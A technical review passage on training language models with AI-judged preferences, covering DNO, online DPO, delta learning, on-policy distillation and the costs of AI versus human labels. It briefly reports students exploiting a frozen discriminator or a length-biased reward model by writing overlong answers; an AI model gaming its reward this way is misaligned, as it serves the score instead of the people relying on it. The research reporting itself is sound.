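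In the rating step, Tsai and colleagues always put the gold response last in the list, so any bias GPT-4o had toward the last position affected that response every time. Neither group had people rate the answers or used a benchmark judge from another developer for these runs. Both would be obvious next tests, as would comparing answers of equal length.

### How often the student must write new answers

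DNO samples new answers once per round, while online DPO, which Guo and colleagues combined with an AI judge in 2024, samples them for every small batch. The student writes two answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the student trains on that choice before the next batch. Tsai and colleagues tried online DPO as a baseline, but after very little tuning it scored below the starting model, as did their SPPO run.

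Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the student that wrote the answers: after every update, after several updates, or never. For comparison, they ran group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards each answer according to how far it exceeds the average for its prompt. The two columns come from separate training runs, one on chat prompts and one on mathematics.

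| New answers | AlpacaEval LC win rate | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 updates | too unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7% | not tested |
| Every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| Every update (GRPO) | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Fresh answers helped a lot on chat prompts, but they did not have to come from the latest student. On mathematics, generating answers with a copy of the student refreshed every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. The chat scores need the same caution as DNO's. The best student scored 62.8% with GPT-4o as the benchmark judge, twenty points lower than with GPT-4 Turbo. Answers grew longer here too, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the researchers limited this by choosing checkpoints on a length-adjusted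 reward. Offline DPO may also have been at a disadvantage, because the chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 updates, so the offline student could train on the same answers nearly fifty times.

Tsai and colleagues cite this study as evidence for sampling periodically, as DNO does, but DNO's intervals between samplings are far longer. The first round in 2024 had about 61,000 new pairs in batches of 64, or about 950 updates, and the first Mistral round in the re-implementation had about 2,000 updates. No study has tested whether DNO would do better with more frequent sampling, but the results on chat prompts suggest that it might.

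Work from 2026 suggests that how long a model can train before it must write new answers depends on the training method. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept an accuracy of 46.3% to 46.6% whether it wrote new answers every 8 updates or every 128. That study used rewards that a program can check, so its result may not carry over to a judge's preferences. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026), GRPO with a correction for outdated samples worked only up to moderate intervals. Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, extended the interval. Round-by-round sampling is still used for preference games. INPO, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it, draws and labels new pairs from the current student in each round.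 Its loss fits the pairs to a fixed target, unlike the DPO loss in practical DNO.

A weak student may do better if it starts with ready-made answers instead of its own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either the ready-made answers in UltraFeedback or new answers from the student. PairRM, a small preference model, chose the winners from both. Llama 3 8B Instruct did better with its own answers from the start. One round raised its LC win rate from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own answers, but only to 27.7% with ready-made ones. The SFT version of Zephyr reached 20.8% after a first round with ready-made answers and 13.7% after one with its own. Its best result, 33.3%, came from ready-made answers followed by its own. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from either kind of answer and got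 worse in the first round with its own.

Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages: a student first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and only then benefits from comparing its own best attempts. If every answer a student can write is poor, the judge can only pick the least bad one. Gold responses let practical DNO cover both stages in one procedure. In the 2024 experiment, they were the preferred answers in half of the new pairs in the first round, when the student's answers were weak, and in only 14% in the third.

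## Controlled tests of whether labels add anything to the teacher's text

In both DNO studies, the strong model wrote answers for the student to learn from and also judged the student's own answers. If most of the student's improvement comes from the strong model's answers, a developer could skip the labels and train on those answers directly.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that this is often the better choice. The researchers, at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, had noticed that popular recipes such as Zephyr's imitated GPT-3.5 in the SFT stage but took their labels from the much stronger GPT-4. The second stage might therefore do little more than make up for the weaker teacher in the first.

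### Imitating the judge

Sharma and colleagues trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families on single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared three kinds of training:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's labels on the other 90%.
3. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

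They kept the SFT share at 10% because Llama 7B had learned quickly from the first examples and hardly improved when trained on all of them instead of 10%. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, which worked better than pairing two student answers. GPT-4 also evaluated the results on the first version of AlpacaEval. A parallel set of runs replaced GPT-4 with Claude as teacher, preference judge and AlpacaEval evaluator.

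For students first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, training on the labels generally raised win rates by more than ten points, with Llama 7B the exception. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this two-stage pipeline for every base model, and the runs with Claude showed the same pattern. When GPT-4 wrote both the SFT answers and the labels, the preference stage added little or nothing to SFT.

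This surprised the researchers because the same judge, with the same prompt, gave the training labels and scored the test answers, which seemed to favour the labels. However, GPT-4 may rate answers higher when they sound like its own, which would favour imitation, since in the main comparison only the models trained to imitate had trained on GPT-4's text. The first version of AlpacaEval also doesn't correct for length, and no people rated the answers.

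The two-stage students also had no better answers to learn from than GPT-3.5's or their own. The main comparison is therefore between training on GPT-4's text and training on GPT-4's judgments of weaker text. In the runs where GPT-4 wrote one answer in every pair, its answer presumably won most of the time, so always marking GPT-4's answer as the better one would have produced nearly the same labels.

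Another experiment, which covered only two models, suggests that the base model matters more than whose answers the judge compares. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two students. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% with pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral scored 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Both models did better with Mistral's pairs, but Llama still scored more than 20 points below Mistral.

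### Why copying can beat feedback

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simplified bandit problem in which a model chooses one of 100 actions and receives a reward. The teacher's choices cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. Another learns a reward function from 500,000 labelled pairs of the student's own choices, then moves to the best policy under the usual KL penalty, with $\beta=0.1$. The imitator ends up with the higher average reward, even though its choices vary more, because the preference data contain almost no excellent actions for the feedback to reinforce.

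The size of the effect follows from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the student's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the student's choices form a bell curve around rank 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the reward rises by 0.01 per rank. The multiplication moves the whole curve up by

$$\frac{0.01\times 10^2}{\beta}=\frac{1}{0.1}=10\ \text{ranks}$$

The student reaches rank 50, still far below the teacher's 80. With $\beta=0.025$ it would reach 80 in one step, but this would require relying on the learned reward four standard deviations from the answers the judge had compared. Sharma and colleagues warn that a student can exploit the reward's errors when $\beta$ is low.

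They also question whether labels cost less than written answers. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a language model has to read both answers to compare them. With a 100-token prompt and 300-token answers, a comparison requires processing at least 700 tokens, while writing one answer requires 400, including the prompt. Which costs more depends on the provider's prices for input and output tokens.

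Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People hired to write thousands of demonstrations may write worse answers than they would choose when comparing answers, so a model can learn something from human preferences that human demonstrations lack. The researchers also expect AI feedback to help when the student's samples include very good answers and the labels are accurate.

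### The baselines in the DNO studies

In Microsoft's DNO experiments, by contrast, the strong model's text seems to have helped little by itself. One baseline gave the DNO starting model four more passes of SFT on the winning answers for the UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo answers replacing any winners written by other models. Its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.76% to only 11.62%, compared with 22.59% for DNO.

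The baseline trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers was probably weaker than it needed to be. Two more passes over the starting model's original SFT data had raised its LC win rate to 15.90%, which is higher than the baseline's. The SFT runs also used a learning rate a tenth as large as most of the other runs. Undertraining would explain part of the gap, though hardly all of it.

The re-implementation doesn't settle whether labels add anything to the teacher's text. Tsai and colleagues ran SFT on the highest-rated UltraFeedback answers, many of them written by models from 2023. Their Llama student's LC win rate rose from 31.7% to 33.7% after three passes, then fell to 24.0% after ten. Their Mistral student got worse from the start. They had a GPT-4o answer to every prompt but did not train a student on those answers alone, which they acknowledge as a missing control. Labels can still teach a student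 something without any teacher text, since their run without gold responses finished five LC points above the starting model.

The results can be reconciled because the students started at different stages of training. Sharma and colleagues began with base models, which had not yet learned to answer questions, and found that the benefit of imitation levels off early. The DNO students had already been through SFT, so they had less to gain from more of it. The choice of base model can't fully explain the difference in results, because both lines of work use Mistral 7B.

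Fresh sampling and repeated rounds probably matter too. Sharma and colleagues collected labels once, on one student answer per prompt, while DNO sampled five new answers per prompt in each of three rounds. In the bell-curve example, four rounds with $\beta=0.1$ move the student from rank 40 to rank 80, the same rank it would reach in a single round with $\beta=0.025$. But with four rounds, the judge compares answers near the student's current level each time, so the student never has to rely on a reward far from the labelled data.

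Sharma and colleagues saw almost no gain from the labels when GPT-4 supplied both the text and the labels, but even a single offline stage of DPO substantially improved the model DNO started from. Differences in benchmarks, opponents or starting points could each explain the disagreement. A decisive test would start from one chat model and give every run the same teacher answers. Some runs would only imitate those answers, while others would also train on several rounds of labels. People or an unrelated model would judge the results.

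### Contrast without a judge

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) came close to that test in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, but no strong model labelled anything. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts, then trained one set of students to imitate the answers with SFT and another against a discriminator, a copy of the student that learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's. The student is trained to raise its own score while the discriminator keeps learning from the student's latest answers.

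Training with the discriminator worked better than SFT for all five students. On held-out chat prompts, GPT-4o scored Qwen2.5 7B at 48.7 before training, 49.2 after SFT and 50.8 after training with the discriminator. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. Human annotators compared the methods for three of the students. In almost all of these comparisons, the discriminator-trained student won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time. The SFT students shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat but scored lower, which suggests that they had copied its wording more than its substance.

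The discriminator had to keep learning, because when Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 updates and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SODA* that a simpler version works nearly as well. They sample one answer per prompt from the untrained student, always mark the teacher's answer as the winner, and run DPO after a short SFT warm-up. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, their method matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 settings and trained ten times faster than the discriminator method.

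In the DNO ablations, always preferring the teacher's answer gave the lowest LC win rate of the three rules for choosing pairs. How far the student is behind the teacher may explain the difference. SODA assumes that a small model's first attempts are almost always worse than the teacher's, in which case a judge's labels would add little. By DNO's third round, the judge preferred the student's answer in many pairs, all of which the rule would have mislabelled. A frontier judge therefore seems most useful once the student sometimes beats its teacher.

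### Pairs of weak answers

A developer may not need high-quality text either. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than what it can already write.

The clearest demonstration uses the trivial skill of writing bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The unequal pairs taught the model to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

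The same idea worked for general ability. Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. Tülu 3's developers had built their preference data from large models' answers and GPT-4o's ratings. Geng and colleagues instead took every winning answer from one small model and every losing answer from an even smaller model in the same family, without judging individual pairs.

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
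|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same answers, with GPT-4o's labels | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

GPT-4o's labels matched the rule that the larger model's response wins on 80.5% of the pairs, and using those labels instead of the rule didn't raise the average. The recipe also performed as well as the original preference data when training another student, OLMo 2 7B.

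Although called "weak", Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the student on average and twice as accurate on the MATH benchmark, so its text could have taught the student some mathematics. The Llama pairs are clearer evidence because Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below the student on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, 75.7% against 76.0%, yet the student rose to 81.5%. The student had also been trained to imitate strong models during SFT, so these results don't show that training can do without strong models altogether.

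Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for a simple linear classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the correct one. The cosine of this angle is $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its vector, on average, along the difference between the teachers' vectors. That difference points partly in the correct direction whenever $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$, however poor both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in high dimensions these are nearly unrelated to the student's own.

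In one example, two teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 are right 60% and 53% of the time, and a student with a cosine of 0.6 is right 70.5% of the time. If all their errors are unrelated, moving the student by a tenth of the difference between the teachers raises its accuracy to 70.8%. Moving it three times as far lowers its accuracy to 70.1%, because the teachers' errors then outweigh the useful part of the difference. Delta learning therefore helps only if the student moves a small enough distance, and the proof doesn't cover language models.

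In Geng and colleagues' experiments with 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger quality gap between the winning and losing answers helped until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Once the winning answers were as good as the student's own, improving them brought little benefit. This is less favourable to strong teachers than Pan and colleagues' finding that better winners consistently help. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good answers less likely, since even the losing answers were far better than what the student could write.

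For many preference datasets, knowing which of two models is better can replace a frontier judge. But DNO ranks several answers from the same student, and that knowledge doesn't help with this.

### Scoring the student's own tokens

On-policy distillation drops preference pairs altogether. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and reports how probable it would have found each token. As Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the method, the reward for token $y_k$ is

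$$a_k=\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})-\log\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is +0.18. Averaged over the student's answers, the reward is highest when the two models assign the same probabilities.

A preference label covers a whole answer, while this method gives a signal at every token and can locate a mistake. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was also wrong but received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the earlier text.

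On-policy distillation has shown large efficiency gains on mathematics. Thinking Machines, an AI company, cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In the company's own replication, a student model went from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that further SFT would have needed about two million. These comparisons concern reasoning, and none of them compares the method with using a judge's preferences on open-ended questions.

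Some evidence on chat behaviour comes from Thinking Machines, which trained Qwen3 8B on company documents mixed with chat data. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from its own earlier version, without a stronger model, then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

On-policy distillation needs no judge, but it does need the teacher's token probabilities. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the teacher and student must also share a tokenizer, the scheme that splits text into tokens, and that the strongest closed models usually offer neither the probabilities nor a shared tokenizer. The method therefore suits developers who have a good open model from the student's family. Developers who want to train a student from a closed model still have to use its text or its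 judgments.

Training on a higher-scoring teacher doesn't always improve the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking and that the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already seen in training.

Training a student to match its teacher also does not train it to surpass the teacher. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a reward to the objective, so that the ideal student favours the teacher's better answers instead of copying all of them equally. On tasks that no program can check, the reward has to come from a person or a judge. A modest judge could be enough, since it would only have to tell the teacher's good answers from its worse ones.

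## What the labels cost: published budgets and prices

Whether a frontier judge is worth using depends partly on its price. The fullest public account comes from Rosset and colleagues, who listed the costs of their larger DNO run, with six rounds of about 100,000 prompts each. Every round had three main expenses:

- **Sampling.** The student wrote five answers to each prompt. This took 18 to 24 hours on 80 A100 processors and cost about \$6,000.
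- **Labelling.** GPT-4 read about 450 million tokens and wrote about 60 million, for about \$34,000.
- **Training.** This took 12 to 24 hours on 16 A100s. Rosset and colleagues give no price but call it the cheapest step. At the hourly rate implied by the sampling bill, it would have cost roughly \$600 to \$1,600.

Labels cost \$0.34 per prompt, more than four-fifths of each round's total cost. GPT-4 scored six answers to each prompt, at just under 6 cents per answer. Six answers can form fifteen pairs, so each possible pair cost about 2.3 cents. Over the six rounds, labelling cost about \$204,000 and sampling \$36,000.

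This account leaves out the cost of the 600,000 gold responses that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, which can only be guessed. At GPT-4's list price in September 2023, \$30 per million input tokens and \$60 per million output tokens, the labels would have cost \$17,100 a round. The actual bill was almost exactly twice that, so the researchers were probably paying about \$60 and \$120. At those rates, and assuming 100-token prompts and 300-token answers, the gold responses would have added about \$25,000 in all.

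Cost also helps explain a gap between DNO's theory and its practice. The algorithm requires pairwise win rates, but Rosset and colleagues had GPT-4 score all six answers in one query for efficiency. If the rubric and question take 600 of the query's 4,500 tokens, each answer takes 650. Comparing all fifteen pairs in both orders would then require thirty queries of about 1,900 tokens each. With 100-token replies, the price would rise from \$0.34 per prompt to about \$3.80, or \$380,000 a round.

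### The same tokens at current prices

Prices have fallen a lot since then. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, at \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens (*Claude Fable 5.2*). It lists the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at \$1 and \$5 (*Pricing*, as of October 2026). OpenAI charges \$10 and \$50 for GPT-6 Astra and \$2 and \$10 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna costs \$0.10 and \$0.50, according to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026).

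The table applies these prices to one round of DNO labels, with 450 million input tokens and 60 million output tokens.

| Judge | Input | Output | One round | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as billed for the DNO run | not itemised | not itemised | \$34,000 | \$204,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 450 × \$10 = \$4,500 | 60 × \$50 = \$3,000 | \$7,500 | \$45,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 450 × \$8 = \$3,600 | 60 × \$40 = \$2,400 | \$6,000 | \$36,000 |
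| GPT-6 Sol | 450 × \$2 = \$900 | 60 × \$10 = \$600 | \$1,500 | \$9,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 450 × \$1 = \$450 | 60 × \$5 = \$300 | \$750 | \$4,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 450 × \$0.10 = \$45 | 60 × \$0.50 = \$30 | \$75 | \$450 |

Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which suits labelling between rounds. The discount would cut the Haiku bill to \$375 a round.

Developers can also run an open-weight judge on rented processors. In *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) estimated the cost of doing this with a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, 135.6 trillion operations per second on each processor, and \$2.50 per processor-hour. On these assumptions, a round of DNO labels would take about 146 processor-hours and cost about \$370. The real cost would probably be higher, because Sarr took the processing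 speed from a training run, and generating text one token at a time uses processors less efficiently. Still, the estimate suggests an open judge of this size could cost far less than a frontier model, though more than the cheapest closed model.

These comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed, which makes current models look cheaper than they are. Many of them reason at length before they reply, and developers pay for that text even when they don't need it. The output price of Claude Opus 5 covers its thinking tokens, according to eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026). If Claude Fable 5.2 thought for 2,000 tokens per prompt, the extra 200 million output tokens would add \$8,000 to a round and raise the total to \$14,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, so the cost of getting the same labels from one model can vary widely.

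### A run on the scale of UltraFeedback

Most developers would need fewer than 600,000 prompts. Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds on UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts and made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half for gold responses and half for ratings. The run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100s. In each round, sampling took three to four hours, rating about two hours with many calls in parallel, and training six to eight hours.

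They report no dollar total, but the whole run would cost roughly \$1,600 today. If each rating used as many tokens as in the DNO run, all the ratings would cost about \$960 at GPT-6 Sol's current prices. Gold responses of 300 tokens would add about \$200, and the processors would cost \$350 to \$450 at \$2.50 an hour.

Tsai and colleagues also used far less processor time for sampling, at 0.11 to 0.15 processor-hours per thousand answers, compared with 2.9 to 3.8 for Rosset and colleagues in the larger DNO run. Both groups used A100s and students of similar size, but Tsai and colleagues used vLLM, a program designed for fast generation, which may explain much of the difference. At their speed, the \$6,000 sampling bill would have been under \$250. A developer who combined fast sampling with a cheap judge would spend more on training than on labels.

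### What people charge

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. Their AI price covers two queries per pair, one in each order. Each query had 830 input tokens and a written rationale of 61 tokens:

$$2\times\left(830\times\frac{0.03}{1000}+61\times\frac{0.06}{1000}\right)=0.057\ \text{dollars}$$

The estimate for human labels uses the average rate for classification tasks on Google Cloud's labelling service, about 11 cents per 50 words. The post and two summaries total 304 words, which gives a price of 67 cents per comparison.

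The comparison uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 models did the labelling in the experiments. It also assumes that one person reads each pair, and it leaves out annotator training, expert pay and the work of setting up the judge. Falling model prices have since widened the gap between human and AI labelling costs. The same two queries would cost 1.8 cents with Claude Fable 5.2, about one thirty-seventh of the 2023 human price.

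Per-word pricing also makes long answers expensive for people to label. The question and six answers in a DNO query total about 3,000 words, assuming the rubric takes 500 tokens. At Google Cloud's rate, having one person read them would cost about \$6.60 per prompt, or \$3.9 million for all 600,000 prompts. Human labels at that price would hardly be feasible for a project like DNO, which has new answers to judge in every round.

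*HRLAIF* (2024) reports an even larger gap in China. Labelling one prompt with nine answers cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5, while having three human annotators label a single pair cost ¥6.3. Nine answers form 36 pairs, so the AI price per pair was about ¥0.009, or one seven-hundredth of the human price. This ratio overstates the saving, because people can rank nine answers without comparing every pair. A version of the AI judge that used several steps for mathematics and multiple-choice questions cost slightly more, at ¥0.35 per prompt, and improved overall accuracy by 9.75%.

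As a rule of thumb, Lambert's textbook puts the cost of a human preference at \$1 or more, sometimes over \$10 per prompt, and the cost of AI feedback at less than a cent. The AI figure is realistic for a short comparison with a mid-priced model, but too low for a frontier model that reads six long answers or reasons before it replies.

Buying human labels also involves contracts and delays. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert describes a small contract that costs about \$500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Teams expect to discard more of the early batches because they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. If a contract buys 100,000 preferences at \$5 each and the team discards a fifth of them, the rest cost \$6.25 each. Buyers may have to book mathematics or coding annotators weeks in advance, and the student model may have changed by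 the time the labels arrive.

Expert prices are much less certain. Sarr puts ordinary annotators at \$0.30 to \$0.67 per pair, domain experts at \$5 to \$50 and rare specialists at \$100 or more, but cites no source for the expert rates. They are at least plausible, since a clinician who earns \$120 an hour and spends ten minutes on a pair would cost \$20 before any agency fee. Comparing that \$20 with a 2-cent AI label makes sense only if the AI judge can do the clinician's job, and the crowd-worker studies don't show that it can.

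All these human prices are for choosing between answers. A written critique costs more because the annotator also has to explain the choice. An annotator paid \$30 an hour who takes three minutes to choose and another twelve to write would cost \$1.50 for the choice alone and \$7.50 with the critique. A judge model can add an explanation for much less. In the DNO run, GPT-4 justified each score in up to 100 words. These justifications took up nearly all of its output tokens and would make up about 40% of the labelling bill at Claude Fable 5.2's prices.

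### From a price per label to a price per usable pair

A low price per label can be misleading because many labels never become training data. DNO discards pairs whose scores are too close and pairs with no answer good enough to be the winner. The table therefore estimates a price per new pair, dividing the larger run's price of \$0.34 per prompt by the number of new pairs each prompt yielded in the smaller run. Answers in the two runs may have differed in length.

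| | Pairs per prompt, full DNO | Cost per pair | Pairs per prompt, restricted DNO | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3.1 | 11 cents | 2.2 | 16 cents |
| Round 2 | 5.2 | 7 cents | 0.9 | 39 cents |
| Round 3 | 2.5 | 13 cents | 0.5 | 68 cents |

A possible pair cost 2.3 cents, but under the full procedure a usable pair cost three to six times as much. Restricted DNO kept only pairs in which the gold response won, and these became rarer as the student improved. By the third round, a usable pair cost as much as Lee and colleagues estimated for a human label.

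Faulty replies also waste money. Tsai and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer scores than there were answers, or numbered them inconsistently. They discarded these replies, so the affected prompts yielded no pairs. Mistral Large formatted its ratings even less consistently, which would offset some of the savings from using an open model.

Iterative training needs new labels in every round because the student's answers change. DNO lowers the cost per training pair by replaying old pairs, which need no new labels. In the third round of the smaller run, up to 40,000 old pairs could join the 50,000 new ones, which would lower that cost from 13 cents to about 7.5. If a fault in the ratings forces a team to go back a round, a run on the scale of the larger DNO experiment loses about \$40,000 of labels and samples.

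Paying for more elaborate judging doesn't always improve the labels. Lee and colleagues found that asking for a rationale raised the judge's agreement with people on summaries from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the rationale made up about 13% of the estimated price. But when they sampled sixteen rationales for each order of the two summaries and averaged the results, agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, even though this took 32 queries per pair instead of two. Lengthening the prompt with eight worked examples also lowered agreement, to 69.8%.

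Developers still need some human labels to find out which of these choices work. Lee and colleagues tested eleven prompts for summaries against existing human labels, using 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. At \$1 each, that many labels would cost \$3,000 to \$4,000. Labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries with Claude Fable 5.2 would now cost less than that, about \$1,700.

The cost of a usable pair, $c$, brings these expenses together:

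$$c=\frac{k\,(t_{\mathrm{in}}\,p_{\mathrm{in}}+t_{\mathrm{out}}\,p_{\mathrm{out}})+s+g+h}{u}$$

- $k$ is the number of times the judge rates the answers to each prompt, for example twice to cover both orders.
- $t_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $t_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the input and output tokens per query, including any hidden reasoning.
- $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the prices per token.
- $s$, $g$ and $h$ are the costs per prompt of sampling, the gold response and human checks.
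- $u$ is the average number of usable pairs per prompt, counting prompts that yield none.

Suppose a developer uses Claude Fable 5.2 to rate six answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Each query has 4,500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, of which 1,400 are reasoning, and costs 11.6 cents. Rating the answers in two different orders costs 23.2 cents. Sampling adds 0.2 cents, and a 300-token gold response adds 1.3 cents. The developer also buys 1,000 human labels at \$1 each to check the judge, which adds 5 cents per prompt. The total is 29.7 cents per prompt. If each prompt yields 3.6 usable pairs, the average over the three rounds of the smaller DNO run, a pair costs just over 8 cents.

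An estimate from the price list alone, assuming one query per prompt, no reasoning and all fifteen pairs kept, would have been 0.4 cents. The full cost is about twenty times higher, but still less than a tenth of the \$1 price of a human choice.

Minimising the cost per pair can still be the wrong goal, because pairs built from the same few answers give the student overlapping information. In the ablations by Tsai and colleagues, sampling one student answer per prompt produced a tenth as many pairs as sampling five, yet the student did equally well. With only two answers to rate, the judge's bill would fall by about 60%. Each pair would cost about four times as much, but the developer would spend less for an equally good student. The cost of a given improvement is the measure that matters, and no published study has compared judges or labelling methods on that basis.

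### Paying once for a reward model or throughout for a judge

The total cost also depends on whether the judge labels data once, to train a reward model, or scores responses throughout training, as in direct RLAIF.

In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiments, labelling about 92,000 pairs in both orders required about 184,000 queries. A live judge would make as many queries after about 1,440 updates at their batch size of 128. Each of its queries would be somewhat cheaper, since the judge reads only one summary and doesn't have to write a rationale.

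Suppose a student writes one million summaries during training, and the judge reads 750 tokens to score each one. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the scoring would cost about \$6,000. Labels for a reward model would cost about \$1,700, or half that with Anthropic's batch discount, which is for requests that can wait and so would not suit a live judge. If developers repeated training five times to try different settings, the live judge would cost \$30,000, while all five runs could use the same reward model. If the live judge reasoned for 500 tokens before each score, every run would cost another \$20,000.

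Using a reward model means training it and running it alongside the student, which takes up memory on the training machines. Keeping it accurate as the student changes requires new labels and more training. But because a developer buys the labels only once, it can afford a better judge. Lee and colleagues say that in their own setup, even a judge larger than PaLM 2 L would not necessarily have been too expensive.

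The results suggest that a small, cheap live judge can compete with a large, expensive one used only for labelling. Against the SFT model, the student with the small live judge did slightly better than the one whose reward model learned from the large judge's labels. This doesn't establish that the live judge was better, because people did not compare the two students directly and the task was short and simple. Still, the results suggest that developers should test a small live judge before paying for a large judge's labels.

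Low prices strengthen the case for a live judge. At GPT-6 Luna's rate, scoring the million summaries would cost about \$75, so even dozens of training runs would be affordable. Idle processors could then cost more than the judge's fees, because training may have to wait for the scores.

DNO falls between the two approaches. It has no reward model to train, and it calls the judge once per prompt in each round. This leaves time to use batch discounts, filter the pairs and have people check a sample before the student trains on them. With a live judge, the student may train on a faulty score before anyone can inspect it.

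## Experiments in which a model judges its own answers

A developer can avoid paying for a judge by having the student rate its own answers. Lee and colleagues came close to this in direct RLAIF, where the judge was a frozen copy of the student from before reinforcement learning. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change along with the student. They wanted to avoid two limits of ordinary RLHF: human preferences cap the quality of the reward model, and the reward model stays frozen while the student improves.

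### One model as writer and judge

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two small datasets from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written and human-ranked answers. The first had 3,200 prompts with highly ranked answers, and the second had 1,630 examples of judging, each with a question, an answer, a short justification and a score. A model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

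Each round then runs as follows.

1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones. In principle the student can do this too, but in the main runs an unchanging Llama 2-Chat 70B did it to save time.
2. The student writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The student scores each answer three times out of five, and the scores are averaged. The rubric adds one point each for relevance, for covering much of the question, for answering its basic elements usefully, for clear and well-organised writing, and for expert quality without padding.
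4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the student on the pairs, and the new version writes and judges in the next round.

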